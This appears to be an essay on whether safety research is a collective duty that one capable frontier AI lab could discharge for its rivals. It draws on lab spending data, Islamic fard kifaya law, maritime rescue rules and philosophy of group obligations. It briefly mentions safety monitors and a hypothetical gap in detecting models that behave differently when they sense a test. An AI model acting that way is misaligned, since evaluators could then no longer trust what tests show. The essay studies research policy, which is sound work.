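# Is AI safety research a collective duty that one capable lab can meet for all?

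## The question and the labs it concerns

A collective duty falls on a group, and the group meets it when enough of its members act, whoever they are. If ten people on a beach see a swimmer in trouble, together they owe the swimmer one rescue, and when one of them brings the swimmer ashore, the other nine have nothing left to do. An individual duty is one that each person or organisation must perform for itself, whatever others do. If the same ten people each owe a bank money and nine of them repay it, the tenth still owes the same amount.

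Research on making advanced AI safe could resemble either case. If it is like the rescue, one capable company could do it and free its rivals from the duty. If it is like the debts, a company that relies on a rival's research still has a duty to do its own. The companies best equipped to do this research are direct competitors, and each has commercial reasons to spend its money on something else.

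The question concerns frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable general AI models of their time. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, lists the largest in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). The list does not include Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, so it is open to argument which labs would share any collective duty. These labs stand apart mostly because of their compute, the processing capacity of specialised chips. At the end of 2025 OpenAI's chips drew about 1.9 gigawatts, enough to power roughly 1.5 million average American homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. Few universities or charities can work at close to that scale.

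### Safety research and safety practice

Safety research is work that produces knowledge, methods or tools that others could in principle use to make AI systems safe. Anthropic, for example, has publicly released tests that check whether a model's written reasoning reflects what actually led it to its answer. Any other lab can run those tests on its own models.

Safety practice is what a lab does to make its own models safe, such as testing, fixing and securing them and deciding whether to release them. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that in August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its frontier training and disclosed that its new safety monitoring adds about 20 percent in compute. That monitoring guards OpenAI's systems, so Google DeepMind has to run its own monitors on its own chips if it wants the same protection.

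Safety research and safety practice contribute to each other. Publishing a design for a better monitor is research, and switching the monitor on is practice. But only research could plausibly be a duty that one lab meets for all, and a lab that no longer owed any research would still have to test and guard the systems it builds. Some US state laws also concern practice, since they require companies to "describe their safety practices", as Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* puts it.

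### Public goods, free-riding and equilibrium

When one lab publishes a working test for deceptive behaviour, rivals can use it without leaving less for the first lab, which has no practical way to exclude those that paid nothing towards it. Economists call something with these two properties a public good. Safety research becomes a public good only if the lab publishes it or shares it in some other way, since secrecy excludes everyone else.

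Public goods are prone to free-riding, which means enjoying a benefit that others provide while contributing less than one's share. A lab is free-riding if it reduces its safety research because a rival publishes good work, and then uses the rival's results. It may do this without being hostile to safety, because it has noticed that the results will be available anyway.

An equilibrium is a set of choices in which nobody gains by changing only their own. It need not be a good outcome. Suppose every lab spends little on safety research, and any lab that spent more would bear the whole cost while its rivals took most of the benefit. Each lab may then do best by continuing to spend little, even though all of them would prefer that everyone spent more.

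### The argument

The case for thinking that one lab could do the job for everyone has four premises. Each of them is open to dispute.

1. *The frontier labs together must see to it that someone does adequate safety research.* Rivals with no common way of making decisions may not be the kind of group that can owe anything, in which case the duty would have to fall on each lab separately or on the most capable one.
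2. *What matters is the result, not who produces it.* Some safety work requires access that only the developer of a model has, and a company that creates a danger may owe part of the remedy in its own right.
3. *Once enough has been done, the other labs are released.* Nobody has an agreed measure of "enough", and new models can make old findings obsolete, so the moment of release may never come or may not last.
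4. *A sufficiently capable lab can do enough.* One lab works mainly on its own models and with its own favoured ideas, and may miss problems that several independent teams would catch.

Any such lab can therefore meet the duty for all labs, so that none of them owes anything more under it.

In this argument, a member is released when its duty ends because others have done, or are doing, what was required. Someone could accept that any lab's research counts towards the total and still deny that it ever releases the other labs, for instance because safety research, unlike a rescue, has no definite end. The conclusion is only that one capable lab can meet the duty for all. The argument gives no reason to expect that one will, and it does not identify which lab should. If several labs could each do enough, each has a reason to wait for another.

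### How much safety research the labs do

The argument is harder to judge because no one knows how much safety research the labs do now. The available figures are based on publications, staff or compute, and they differ in what counts as safety research.

The most detailed attempt to measure labs' safety research from their publications is Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026). It covers 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (2016 to 2025), 86 from Anthropic's (2021 to 2025) and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index, which starts in 2023. Finke gave only the titles to Gemini, a Google language model, which assigned each one a probability of being about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke then rounded the safety probability to a yes or no and fitted a curve for each company to estimate how its safety share changed over time.

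The result is a trend for each lab rather than a single percentage. OpenAI's safety share has been rising, Google DeepMind's has risen slightly, and Anthropic's has fallen. Finke calls Anthropic's decline "very robust" and found it surprising, since Anthropic has the strongest reputation for safety of the three. Finke concluded that people judging OpenAI and Anthropic only by their current output might rank them equally.

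There are good reasons not to rely on that ranking. The 90 percent confidence intervals for the companies overlap or nearly do. A paper in an index differs from a post on a company's front page, and OpenAI seems to be more selective about what it posts than Anthropic is. Every item counts the same, whether it took two people a week or twenty people a year. Finke also suggested that Anthropic's decline may only reflect more posts from the product side of the company, which would lower the safety share of its posts without any change in safety research.

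When Finke posted the analysis to the forum LessWrong, a reader pointed out that the count had missed a separate alignment blog where Anthropic puts much of its safety work. The discussion under *How much of AI labs research is safety* names fifteen missing items, including the reasoning tests described above, and adds that there are many others. Nearly all fifteen are about safety, and together they are equal to more than a sixth of the 86 Anthropic posts in the sample. Several report work from 2025, one of the years in which the curve goes down, so at least part of Anthropic's apparent decline is probably an artefact of where the company posts.

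Even a complete list would mislead, because labs do not publish safety and capability research at the same rate. Capability research, which makes models more powerful, is commercially valuable, and labs keep most of it secret. Suppose a lab finishes 100 projects in a year, 5 on safety and 95 on capability, and publishes 4 of the safety projects and 5 of the others. An outsider counting the nine publications would put the safety share at 44 percent, when the true figure is 5 percent. Google DeepMind's share is distorted in the opposite direction. Another commenter on Finke's post observed that it publishes a great deal of ordinary science, which raises the total and makes the safety share look smaller.

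Finke replied that successful capability results should eventually become public, perhaps after six months. Recent evidence suggests otherwise. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the independent evaluator METR unusual access to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. A company that withholds such information from readers of a safety assessment is unlikely to publish it six months later.

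Publication counts measure total research effort badly, but they are relevant to one part of the argument. Research can relieve other labs of any of their duty only if it reaches them, so published work matters more to the argument than total effort does.

Staff numbers avoid the problem of secrecy, but they depend on how safety work is defined. In a March Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) wrote that the people working on AI safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight, and that investment in such roles looked like "a rounding error" beside the money going into more powerful systems. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of the column, gives the underlying figures as about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 percent overall. OpenAI had roughly 200 of these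 staff and xAI two or three, which would leave about 170 for Anthropic and Google DeepMind combined.

Olson called the estimate rough, and as Mentat notes, it does not define a safety role. The term could cover people who study how to align models, attack a model before its release to find its weaknesses, deal with abusive users or write policy, and several of those jobs are safety practice. The *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* used a narrower definition and counted 604 full-time technical safety workers across the whole field, universities and non-profits included, with 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. Hiring between the two counts may explain some of the gap between 15 and 200 at OpenAI, but it is unlikely to explain most of it.

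Compute is the newest measure. In September 2026 Anthropic published an estimate that safety work had used about 6 percent of its research and development compute in the week of 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The figure was part of *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic's proposal for numbers that the public should be able to follow. Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026) reported that the company included compute because its allocation shows where a developer is putting its effort and because it is among the easiest inputs to verify. However, the figure is the company's own estimate for a single week, and it gives little weight to research that depends more on talented people than on compute.

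Six percent is well below the two benchmarks that Gan (2026) cites in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. In 2024 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote 20 percent of the compute it had secured so far to aligning superintelligent systems over four years. The pledge was smaller than it sounds because it covered a fixed stock of chips, and OpenAI's total grew about seventeenfold in the next two years. If "secured" meant roughly the capacity that Epoch AI estimates for 2023, equivalent to 103,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a fifth of it comes to a little over 1 percent of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Counting chips already on order in 2023 would raise that figure.

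A small share of a frontier lab's budget can still be a great deal of money. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and Gan calculates from the company's own accounts that serving paying customers took at most 27 to 38 percent of its compute spending. If about two thirds of the $10 billion went to research, and if the July week was typical, safety work used roughly $400 million of compute in three months. Whether one lab can do enough for everybody depends on that amount and what it buys. The percentage is more relevant to whether the lab is doing its fair share.

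Ordinary financial reporting gives little information about safety spending. Epoch AI's breakdown of AI companies' spending has categories for research compute, other compute, staff and a remainder, but none for safety. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes regular disclosures that would list classifiers that check for misuse separately from research with minimal effects on capability. This is close to the distinction between practice and research.

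Even then, somebody has to decide which work counts as safety and which as capability. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and a better product. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, think the boundary is too fuzzy for any classification to track exactly, and would rather label too much work as capability research than too little. Dean and Larsen likewise count any compute that advances capability at all as capability work, even if it also improves safety. Under a rule that strict, Anthropic's safety share for the same week in July could be lower than the 6 percent it reported.

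## Duties that are met for everyone once enough people act

No matter how much safety research a lab does, it can free its rivals from a shared duty only if one member of a group can meet that duty for everyone. Muslim jurists worked out detailed rules for duties of this kind between the ninth and fourteenth centuries. They called such a duty *fard kifaya*, a duty of sufficiency, because it is enough for some people to act. Individual duties, such as the five daily prayers, are *fard ayn*.

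In Islamic law, a collective duty no longer binds the rest once some people perform it, but everyone is at fault if nobody does. Miqdadi (2026), in *The Communal Obligation (Al-Wajib 'ala al-Kifayah)*, a guide to the rules from Jordan's fatwa department, describes it as a middle case, as strictly binding as an individual duty, though any one person may leave it undone while others are performing it.

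The usual examples are burying the dead, saving a drowning person and defending the community in war, but jurists applied the idea much more widely. Wahb's *Fard Kifayah* (2021) includes fostering orphans, feeding the hungry, appointing judges, farming, weaving and mathematics among its examples. In *The Book of Knowledge*, written around 1100, the theologian al-Ghazzali counted medicine and arithmetic as collective duties because a community that lacked them would be in serious difficulty. If one person can practise the subject, no one else in the community has to learn it. He thought studying the finer points of either science was praiseworthy but not obligatory.

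### Who owes the duty at first

Most jurists held that a collective duty begins as a duty of every capable person. A minority, which Miqdadi identifies with a theological school called the Mu'tazila, held that it falls on some unspecified part of the community. They argued that if everyone owed the act, the duty could end only when everyone had acted. The majority replied that nobody can obey a command without knowing whom it addresses, and that people it did not address could hardly be at fault for ignoring it. The thirteenth-century jurist al-Qarafi added that if everyone owes the act from the start, the wish to escape punishment gives each person a motive to do it.

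The minority had a point, because it is not obvious how a duty that binds everyone could end when only some people act. Al-Juwayni, who taught al-Ghazzali, compared the community to the guarantor of a debt, who is liable for the money until the debtor or anyone else pays it. So a duty can bind one person and end when somebody else acts, without contradiction.

The majority view also holds that people who cannot perform the duty themselves must urge those who can. If someone is drowning, a bystander who cannot swim would still have to call someone who can.

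### Why one person's action frees the others

Al-Qarafi held that the bystanders are free because the rescue has achieved the purpose of the duty, which was to save the swimmer. He rejected the explanation that the rescuer acts as everyone's proxy, much as a lawyer signs a contract for a client. In his view, the bystanders would be just as free if the rescuer had never thought of them. Another jurist, Ibn al-Hajj, advised people who perform a collective duty to intend it on behalf of their fellow Muslims as well as themselves. On al-Qarafi's account, that intention may be admirable, but nobody's release depends on it.

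If the purpose is what counts, who performs the duty should matter only where it affects the purpose. Wahb gives an example from the jurist al-Mawardi. Acquiring religious knowledge is a collective duty that binds everyone, including impious people, but an impious scholar's studies do not release the others because the community should not accept that scholar's rulings. Al-Shirazi asked whether angels or jinn could meet a duty for human beings. A possible precedent was the tradition that angels washed the body of Hanzala, a companion of the Prophet. In secular terms, the question is whether work by outsiders counts towards what the group owes.

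Al-Qarafi and two fourteenth-century jurists, al-Subki and al-Zarkashi, distinguished duties that people need to perform only once from duties they must perform whenever the need arises. A duty is exhaustible if one performance achieves its whole purpose. Rescuing the swimmer is exhaustible because nobody can do it a second time. A duty is inexhaustible if each further performance adds some benefit. Scholarship is inexhaustible, and so is the funeral prayer, because it is meant to intercede for the dead person and a second group's prayer adds to the first.

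Al-Zarkashi held that a duty can be inexhaustible, in that there is always more good to do, without binding everyone at all times. In his view, someone who takes up scholarship when others are already engaged in it is still performing a duty, not doing something optional. Yet the same person may leave scholarship alone for as long as others are handling it.

People are less easily released from a collective duty when their contributions differ and its purpose needs all of them. In Miqdadi's account, al-Subki gives the example of defensive war. Each soldier achieves something distinct, so no soldier makes another redundant, and every available person keeps the duty until the community reaches its objective.

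Some collective duties also last only as long as a particular danger does. Al-Ghazzali wrote that pilgrims had to hire guards only because bandits attacked the route, and that the guards would be unnecessary if the attacks stopped. He said the same about theologians, whom the community needed only because others had begun to spread false doctrines.

### When the duty becomes individual

Wahb reports that scholars agree that a collective duty becomes an individual one when only one person is available to perform it. Miqdadi gives the example of the only doctor in a remote village, who cannot refuse to practise on the grounds that medicine is a duty of the whole community. Likewise, if a country needs every capable person as a soldier, each of them has an individual duty to fight.

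There was less agreement about whether a person who has started must finish. The answers that Miqdadi collects depend on the kind of work:

- A soldier who has joined the battle line must stay there, because a retreat would break the army's morale.
- Someone who has begun a funeral prayer must complete it out of respect for the dead, even if plenty of other people are praying.
- A student may give up a subject halfway, because each question in it is independent of the next, unlike the parts of a prayer.

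According to Wahb, scholars judged each case by how great the need was and how practical meeting it would be, and avoided a general theory. Wahb also suggests that if a student is not allowed to abandon training that the community needs, the community might owe the student help in completing it.

### Believing that somebody else has acted

People often do not know whether anyone else has done what was needed. The jurists decided that reasonably assuming someone had was enough to release them from the duty, because requiring certainty would have caused great hardship. In the fourteenth century, al-Isnawi applied this to a community of several groups. If every group assumes that another has acted, none has to act. If every group assumes that nobody has acted, all must act, and all sin if they do not. If their assumptions differ, only the groups that assume nobody has acted must act.

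If every group assumes that another has acted, a body may lie unburied although nobody has done wrong. This seems to conflict with the doctrine's second clause, which puts everyone at fault when nobody performs the duty. Al-Isnawi's answer was to make a person's liability depend on what that person reasonably assumed, which settles who deserves blame but leaves the duty unperformed.

Jurists put some limits on the excuse, since a person needs grounds for assuming that others have met the duty. Ibn Qudamah imagined a person who knows of a death but not whether anyone has washed the body and prayed over it. On the majority view, this person must find out, because a duty that certainly exists does not lapse when it is uncertain whether somebody has met it. On the minority view, the person need not check, because the command may never have applied to them. Miqdadi objects that this view would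 encourage apathy, since anybody could claim to be outside the group that the command addressed.

Al-Ghazzali likewise limited the excuse of ignorance by including a duty to investigate. Some theorists also held that if a community neglects a duty, the fault extends to everyone who knew of the need and was able to meet it, however far away they live.

### Neglected duties come first

Many scholars of al-Ghazzali's time devoted themselves to legal disputation and defended it as a collective duty. Al-Ghazzali answered them with the case of a man who finds people about to die of thirst. He could give them water, but he studies cupping instead, the drawing of blood as a medical treatment, on the grounds that a town without a cupper would perish. When someone tells him that the region already has several cuppers, he insists that cupping is still a collective duty. He is right, but several people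 are already meeting that duty, and nobody is giving the thirsty people water.

Al-Ghazzali had a real shortage of Muslim physicians in mind. He complained that towns were crowded with jurists, while in many of them the only physicians were non-Muslims, whose testimony Islamic law did not accept. He thought people preferred law because it led to the management of endowments, control over orphans' property, and government posts, while medicine did not.

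He also held that nobody should take up a collective duty while they still have an individual duty to meet. He compared a scholar who does so to someone who neglects prayer and goes into the clothing trade, claiming that people would otherwise have to pray naked.

Al-Juwayni instead ranked collective duties above individual ones, because a person who neglects an individual duty harms only himself, while neglect of a collective duty harms the whole community. Miqdadi prefers to decide case by case. For example, saving a drowning person comes before an obligatory prayer, even if the time for the prayer runs out, but a funeral is no reason to miss the Friday prayer.

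### Release from a duty to rescue at sea

Modern maritime law has a collective duty with a much stricter rule about release. Under Regulation 33 in the navigation chapter of the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), when a ship in a position to help receives a signal that people are in distress, its master "is bound to proceed with all speed to their assistance" (*SOLAS V on safety of navigation*, 2002). If ten such ships receive the signal, all ten masters have this duty.

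A master who cannot go to help, or who considers it unreasonable or unnecessary, must record the reason in the ship's log-book and inform the search and rescue service. The master of the ship in distress, or the rescue service, may then requisition the ships that seem best able to help, after consulting as far as possible with the masters who have answered. The requisitioned ships must continue towards the ship in distress.

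The other masters are released from the duty if they learn that the rescuers have not requisitioned their ship but have requisitioned at least one other, which is complying. They are also released if the people in distress, the rescue service or the master of a ship that has reached those people tells them that help is no longer needed.

So a master may not turn back just because somebody closer has probably gone to help. Masters need information before they are released, and in the second situation the regulation lists who can give it. The rule is more lenient than al-Qarafi's in one respect, because masters whose ships are not needed can leave once another requisitioned ship is on its way, before anybody has reached the people in the water.

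The International Maritime Organization's *Resolution MSC.153(78)* (2004) amended the regulation but left both grounds for release unchanged. It widened the duty so that any "information" about people in distress now triggers it, whether or not they have sent a signal. It also requires governments to cooperate to relieve a master of responsibility for survivors taken on board, with as little further deviation from the planned voyage as possible, provided that this does not put more lives at risk. Without such a rule, the rescuing ship could be left with survivors whom no port would accept.

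An appendix to the same chapter covers a patrol, managed by the United States, that looks for icebergs in the North Atlantic. Governments whose ships pass through the area during the ice season do not need patrols of their own, but they undertake to pay a share of the cost in proportion to their shipping tonnage there.

### The same rules applied to labs

Extending the rules of the jurists and of SOLAS to AI labs is only an analogy, because the people who wrote them did not have AI companies in mind, and the jurists' duties rest on a religious authority that most companies do not recognise. The analogy is useful because it shows conditions that the simple picture of a rescue omits.

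On al-Qarafi's account of release, it would not matter why a lab did its safety research or whether its rivals had asked for it. A test Anthropic published mainly to improve its reputation would count towards the common duty as long as it worked and other labs could use it. Good university research would count too, but results a lab kept secret would not. But under al-Mawardi's rule about the impious scholar, a company's findings would not release other labs if they had good reason to doubt them, for example because the company had a commercial interest in reassuring results.

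Safety research probably includes all the kinds of duty that the jurists distinguished. If every lab uses the same flawed software and one publishes a complete fix, no duty to find one remains. Research into how models acquire their goals is more like scholarship. A second lab that joined in would still be performing a duty, but on al-Zarkashi's view it could stay out while others were handling the work. Tests that only a model's developer can run resemble the contributions of different soldiers. Each lab's tests cover a different model, so the first lab's work would not release the others from their duty.

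The claim that one lab can act for all is most plausible when that lab is far ahead of the others. But the leading lab is then in the same position as the village doctor. If no other lab could do the research, the leader would have an individual duty to do it and could not wait for a rival to begin. The less capable labs would still have to urge the leader to act until it did, and under an arrangement like the ice patrol they would also pay part of the cost.

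Like the student, a lab that had announced a research programme could usually abandon it if others were continuing the work. But if other labs had stopped their own work because they were relying on the announced programme, the lab would be more like the soldier. Withdrawing without warning could then leave nobody working on the problem, which might be worse than if the lab had never started.

Suppose two labs both know that nobody has a reliable way to tell whether a model behaves differently when it detects a test. Each assumes the other is working on the problem, so neither works on it. By al-Isnawi's rule neither is at fault, provided its assumption was reasonable. The jurists tolerated such assumptions because constant checking would have been too hard on ordinary believers. That excuse is much weaker for a frontier lab, which has only a handful of rivals, employs people who read their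 publications, and can ask them what they are working on. If a rival will not answer and has published nothing, the lab has little ground for assuming that usable results are on the way. A general reputation for safety, like Anthropic's, would not be enough to show that a company had dealt with this particular problem.

If a lab's own safety practice is an individual duty, al-Ghazzali's order of priorities would put it first. A lab could not excuse a failure to test its model by pointing to the papers it had published for everyone else. Al-Juwayni ranked individual duties below collective ones because neglecting an individual duty hurts only the person responsible. That reasoning fits AI labs poorly, since a lab that releases an untested model may hurt many other people.

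A lab would have to begin with serious research problems that nobody was working on, even if its staff were better known for something else. Commercial incentives could easily lead several labs to crowd into safety work that also improves their products, as al-Ghazzali's contemporaries crowded into law, and leave less profitable problems unattended.

The SOLAS rule would be the hardest for labs to satisfy. A lab that declined to work on a problem it could help with would have to record its reasons and tell someone. It could stop only after learning that a suitable rival had taken on the problem and was working on it, or that the problem no longer needed attention. At sea, a rescue service can choose which ships respond and tell the others, but no body has the power to assign research among rival labs. A lab that leaves a problem to its competitors therefore usually does so without being told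 that any of them is working on it.

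## Who holds the duty: the labs together, each lab, or the most capable

The first premise of the argument gives a duty to the frontier labs together. Many philosophers think that only an agent, something that can form goals, make decisions and act on them, can have a duty. OpenAI and Google DeepMind are agents in this sense because companies have procedures for deciding what to do. The set of all frontier labs has no such procedure. If only agents can have duties, the labs together seem to have no duty.

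In *Can a Random Collection of Individuals Be Morally Responsible?* (1970), the philosopher Virginia Held described a case in which that conclusion is hard to accept. Seven strangers are in a subway car. One of them pushes the smallest to the floor, then beats and strangles the victim, who dies within five minutes. The other five do nothing. None of them could have subdued the attacker alone, but two or more very probably could have, without serious injury to themselves.

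Held concluded that the five were morally responsible, as a group, for failing to act, even though it seems that nobody failed in any duty. None of the five could have stopped the attack alone, and nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do. The five together could have stopped it, but they are not an agent.

Later philosophers have tried to explain how that could be true. They write about bystanders, armies and world poverty, and have not themselves applied their views to AI companies.

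### Duties of unorganised groups

One response is to deny that only agents have duties. Wringe, in *Collective Obligations*, imagines two people who share an office when the roof begins to collapse. They have to warn somebody by email, but only one knows enough about roofs to describe the damage, and only the other can use email. Wringe holds that the pair has a duty to send the warning, and that this shared duty explains why one must dictate and the other must type.

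If the two swapped abilities, the pair would still owe the same warning, but the person who had to dictate would now have to type. Wringe concludes that the shared duty is more basic because it stays the same while the individual duties change. A sceptic could reply that each person simply has a duty to cooperate in preventing harm. Wringe disagrees because people in such a situation start by seeing a problem they face together, rather than a problem of their own that they need help with.

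Wringe thinks a set of people can have duties only if it is at least capable of becoming an agent, which may rule out a set consisting of Zinedine Zidane, a philosopher and Wringe's seven-year-old son. The inhabitants of Germany in 1945 had no working political system, but they could create one, and they plausibly had a duty to do so to put leading Nazis on trial. The frontier labs are far fewer and can reach each other easily, so on this view they could share a duty now, before they have any joint organisation.

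Schwenkenbecher (2013), in *Joint Duties and Global Moral Obligations*, objects to an earlier version of Wringe's view. She argues that nobody can have a duty that somebody else do something, and an organisation is a separate agent from its members. They may manage to set it up, but no single member then controls its decisions. If the labs founded a joint research institute and it voted to study the wrong problem, a lab that had voted against the plan could not correct this. On this view, each lab could owe at most help in founding the institute.

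### Duties held jointly

Schwenkenbecher keeps the principle that only agents have duties and assigns the duty to the individuals. Five passers-by see a car crash. Two of them secure the road, one calls an ambulance and two pull the driver out. None of them could have saved the driver alone, and they are not an organisation, but they can act together, as two people can dance together, so they hold the duty jointly. In Held's case, each of the five bystanders is guilty of failing in a joint duty.

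Each member's duty depends on the others. A member must contribute until there is reason to believe that the goal has been achieved or that too few others will do their part. Before giving up, members must make a reasonable attempt to persuade the unwilling. A bystander who cannot get help to restrain an attacker may still have to call the police.

Conditional duties of this kind can lead to deadlock. Suppose two labs each promise to fund a joint programme if the other does. Neither has promised to go first, so both can keep their word and do nothing. Schwenkenbecher adopts a solution from the philosopher Robert Goodin, in which each lab also promises to pay if the other would pay in return. The first lab has already promised to pay if the second does, which meets the condition in the second lab's new promise. The second lab must therefore pay, and by the same reasoning so must the first.

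Joint duties are most plausible in small groups whose members can communicate. Schwenkenbecher argues that humanity has no joint duty to end poverty, because people cannot all form a common goal and act on it together. A handful of labs can, although they have a reason not to cooperate that the passers-by did not have, which is that they are commercial rivals.

The weakness of this view is that labs can easily escape the duty. If research needs every lab to contribute, and one lab has good reason to think its rivals will not, it no longer owes its share, even if it never cared about the research and is relieved to have an excuse.

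### Three kinds of group

Stephanie Collins also holds that only agents have duties, but rejects joint duties. Gendreau (2020), in *Group Duties*, a review of Collins's book of the same name, explains that Collins sorts all groups into three kinds:

- A *collective* has a shared procedure for making decisions, and the procedure can take account of moral concerns. A state is a collective, and so is a group of friends deciding what to do at the weekend.
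- The members of a *coalition* share a goal and are willing to work together for it, but have no procedure for deciding how. Everyone in the world who wants to reduce greenhouse gas emissions might form a coalition.
- A *combination* is any other group, such as the people who happen to be walking down a street.

Only collectives can have duties as groups. In the other two kinds of group, each member has a duty to respond to the others so that they either bring about the result or form a collective that can, if no other group is better placed to do it. On a beach, that could mean seeing what other people are doing to help a drowning swimmer and taking on whatever task is left.

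Each lab is a collective, but the labs together are not, because they have no common procedure that binds them. The kind of standards body some labs are planning might supply one. Whether the labs are a coalition depends on how broadly their goal is described. Most of them say they want advanced AI to be safe, and if that is enough, they resemble a coalition. If the goal is to make sure somebody does adequate safety research, each lab would also have to believe that its rivals share that goal and will adjust their own work to it. There is little sign of that across the industry, so for this purpose the labs are closer to a combination, perhaps with a smaller coalition inside it.

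On Collins's account, then, the first premise is false as it stands. The labs have no duty as a group, but each lab has a duty to find out what the others are doing, fit its own work to theirs, and help set up a common procedure if the research needs one.

Schwenkenbecher (2020), in *The Epistemology of Group Duties*, objects that the lines between the three kinds of group are "razor-thin". Two strangers on a beach who exchange a worried look become a coalition, and if one then follows the other's instructions, they become a collective. Schwenkenbecher finds it odd that a few words could create a new holder of duties, and thinks it matters more what each person knows about the problem and about the others. Likewise, what a lab should do depends more on what it knows about its rivals' work than on whether the labs have signed a joint statement.

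### Standing ready to act

Aas (2015), in *Distributing Collective Obligation*, raises a different objection to Collins's view. Suppose the people on a beach could save a swimmer by forming a human chain, but are all too lazy to try. Collins would say that each of them wrongly failed to organise the others. But since everyone was lazy, nobody would have achieved anything by trying, so it is hard to see why anyone had a duty to try. Collins has replied to a similar worry that people should still signal that they are willing if doing so is no burden, so that the others know the failure is theirs alone.

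Aas argues that the people on the beach had a duty as a group and failed in it. Aas reaches this view by asking what excuses a member whose contribution would be useless without the others. The philosopher Holly Lawford-Smith had proposed that members must do their part unless they reasonably believe that the others will not. Aas tests this on the bodyguards of the Roman emperor Caligula, who could kill him only by acting together and could not safely discuss it. No guard knows whether the others would join in, and a failed attempt would be disastrous. A guard who waits therefore has a good excuse, even though he is not at all sure that the others would refuse.

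Now suppose that some guards would join in if they became confident that the rest would, while others would hang back even then. All of them have the same doubts and do nothing, but only the first kind have met their duty. Aas concludes that a member is excused only if they reasonably doubt that the others will act and are ready to act if that doubt disappears.

Being ready can include removing obstacles. Aas considers German army officers who might have plotted against Hitler but whose code of honour forbade the lies needed to evade the secret police. If a plot was possible only without the code, the officers had to be willing to give it up, provided this was not too much to ask of them.

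Aas also discusses the great powers that failed to stop Germany in 1939. They are the nearest parallel to the labs, because each power was an organised agent but the group was not. Aas proposes three questions for deciding whether such a group has a duty. For the labs, the answers might be as follows.

1. *Can the members make themselves ready?* A lab can set aside money and staff for work that it will start if its rivals do the same. But Aas suggests that internal politics may have made some of the powers of 1939 incapable of doing their part, and a lab whose investors would replace any management that tried might be in a similar position.
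2. *Do they have enough reason to?* The possible harm is very large, and each lab would lose less ground by contributing if its rivals contributed too.
3. *If they were all ready, would the group probably act?* The labs would have to know that the others were ready, and they could tell each other or announce it publicly. They would also have to agree on what to study.

If the answers are yes, Aas conjectures, there is no good reason left to deny that the labs have a duty together, and the group is then an agent in a minimal sense. Collins would object that a group's "trying" is only several members trying at once, because the group itself makes no decision.

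People who side with Collins can still accept Aas's demanding account of what excuses a member. A lab that says it would do more safety research if its rivals did has met only half of the condition. That is easy to say, and outsiders cannot see whether the lab is sincere. An approved budget that takes effect when a named rival makes a similar commitment would be much better evidence.

### Duties that leave room for choice

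Even if the labs share a duty, it may be unclear how much research each owes. Similarly, most people think they must give something to the poor but may choose how much and to whom. Philosophers call such duties imperfect. They are puzzling because a duty is something one must do, which seems to leave no room for choice.

Schroeder, in *Imperfect Duties, Group Obligations, and Beneficence*, suggests that the precise duty belongs to a group. Society must feed everyone who is starving, but it could do so through taxes, incentives or larger donations from people who already give. Until society chooses a plan, there is no fact about exactly what each member owes. Members have less choice when their part is the same under every reasonable plan. For example, if only one person is near enough to save a drowning child, that person must do it under any reasonable plan.

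A group cannot always form a plan by adding up its members' opinions. Suppose three labs agree that they should jointly fund at least one of three research programmes, but each favours a different one and opposes the other two. Every programme then loses by two votes to one, although all three labs voted to fund something. Schroeder uses an example with this structure, a company board choosing between cost cuts, to show that a group must go through some process of its own to arrive at a plan.

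Schroeder notes that organisations can have imperfect duties as members of larger groups, so the account could cover labs. Together, the labs would owe a definite result, adequate safety research, but each lab would have some choice about its part. A lab could not choose to do nothing if every reasonable plan required something of it. As long as the labs were failing to meet their shared duty, each would also have a duty to help organise the group.

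Schroeder's view explains why it is so hard to say what any one lab owes, but it assumes much of what is in dispute, including that groups can have duties that do not reduce to their members' duties. It also gives labs a reason to avoid agreeing on a plan, since each has more freedom without one. The duty to help the group organise is essential to the view, because without it a lab could protect its freedom by keeping the others disorganised.

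### If one lab could do enough alone

In most of these cases nobody can achieve the result alone, which is why it is hard to find anyone who had the duty. Held's case takes at least two bystanders, and the office case takes someone who knows about roofs and someone who can use email. But the argument about labs is that one sufficiently capable lab *can* do enough. If that is true, such a lab cannot excuse itself by saying it would have needed help. It can have an ordinary duty of its own, which ends if another lab does the work first.

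This is close to the view of most Muslim jurists, who held that a collective duty begins as a duty of every capable person. This view does not require the labs to be an agent, a coalition or any other group. The first premise could be that *each capable lab must ensure that adequate safety research is done, by doing it or by making sure that another lab does*. This version avoids the objection that only agents have duties.

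If no lab can do enough alone, the duty would have to be a joint duty of Schwenkenbecher's kind, a group duty of the kind Wringe and Aas defend, or at least a set of what Collins describes as duties to respond to one another. All these accounts require a lab to do more than wait. They disagree mainly about whether the group also has a duty, and about what excuses a lab whose rivals refuse to help.

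### Ability and contribution

The argument that a lab should do the research because it is capable of doing it needs a further premise, the ability principle, which says that a duty falls on whoever is best able to meet it. By this principle, the strongest swimmer on the beach should go into the water to make a rescue. Experiments have tested the separate question of whether people really leave a task to the person who can do it most easily.

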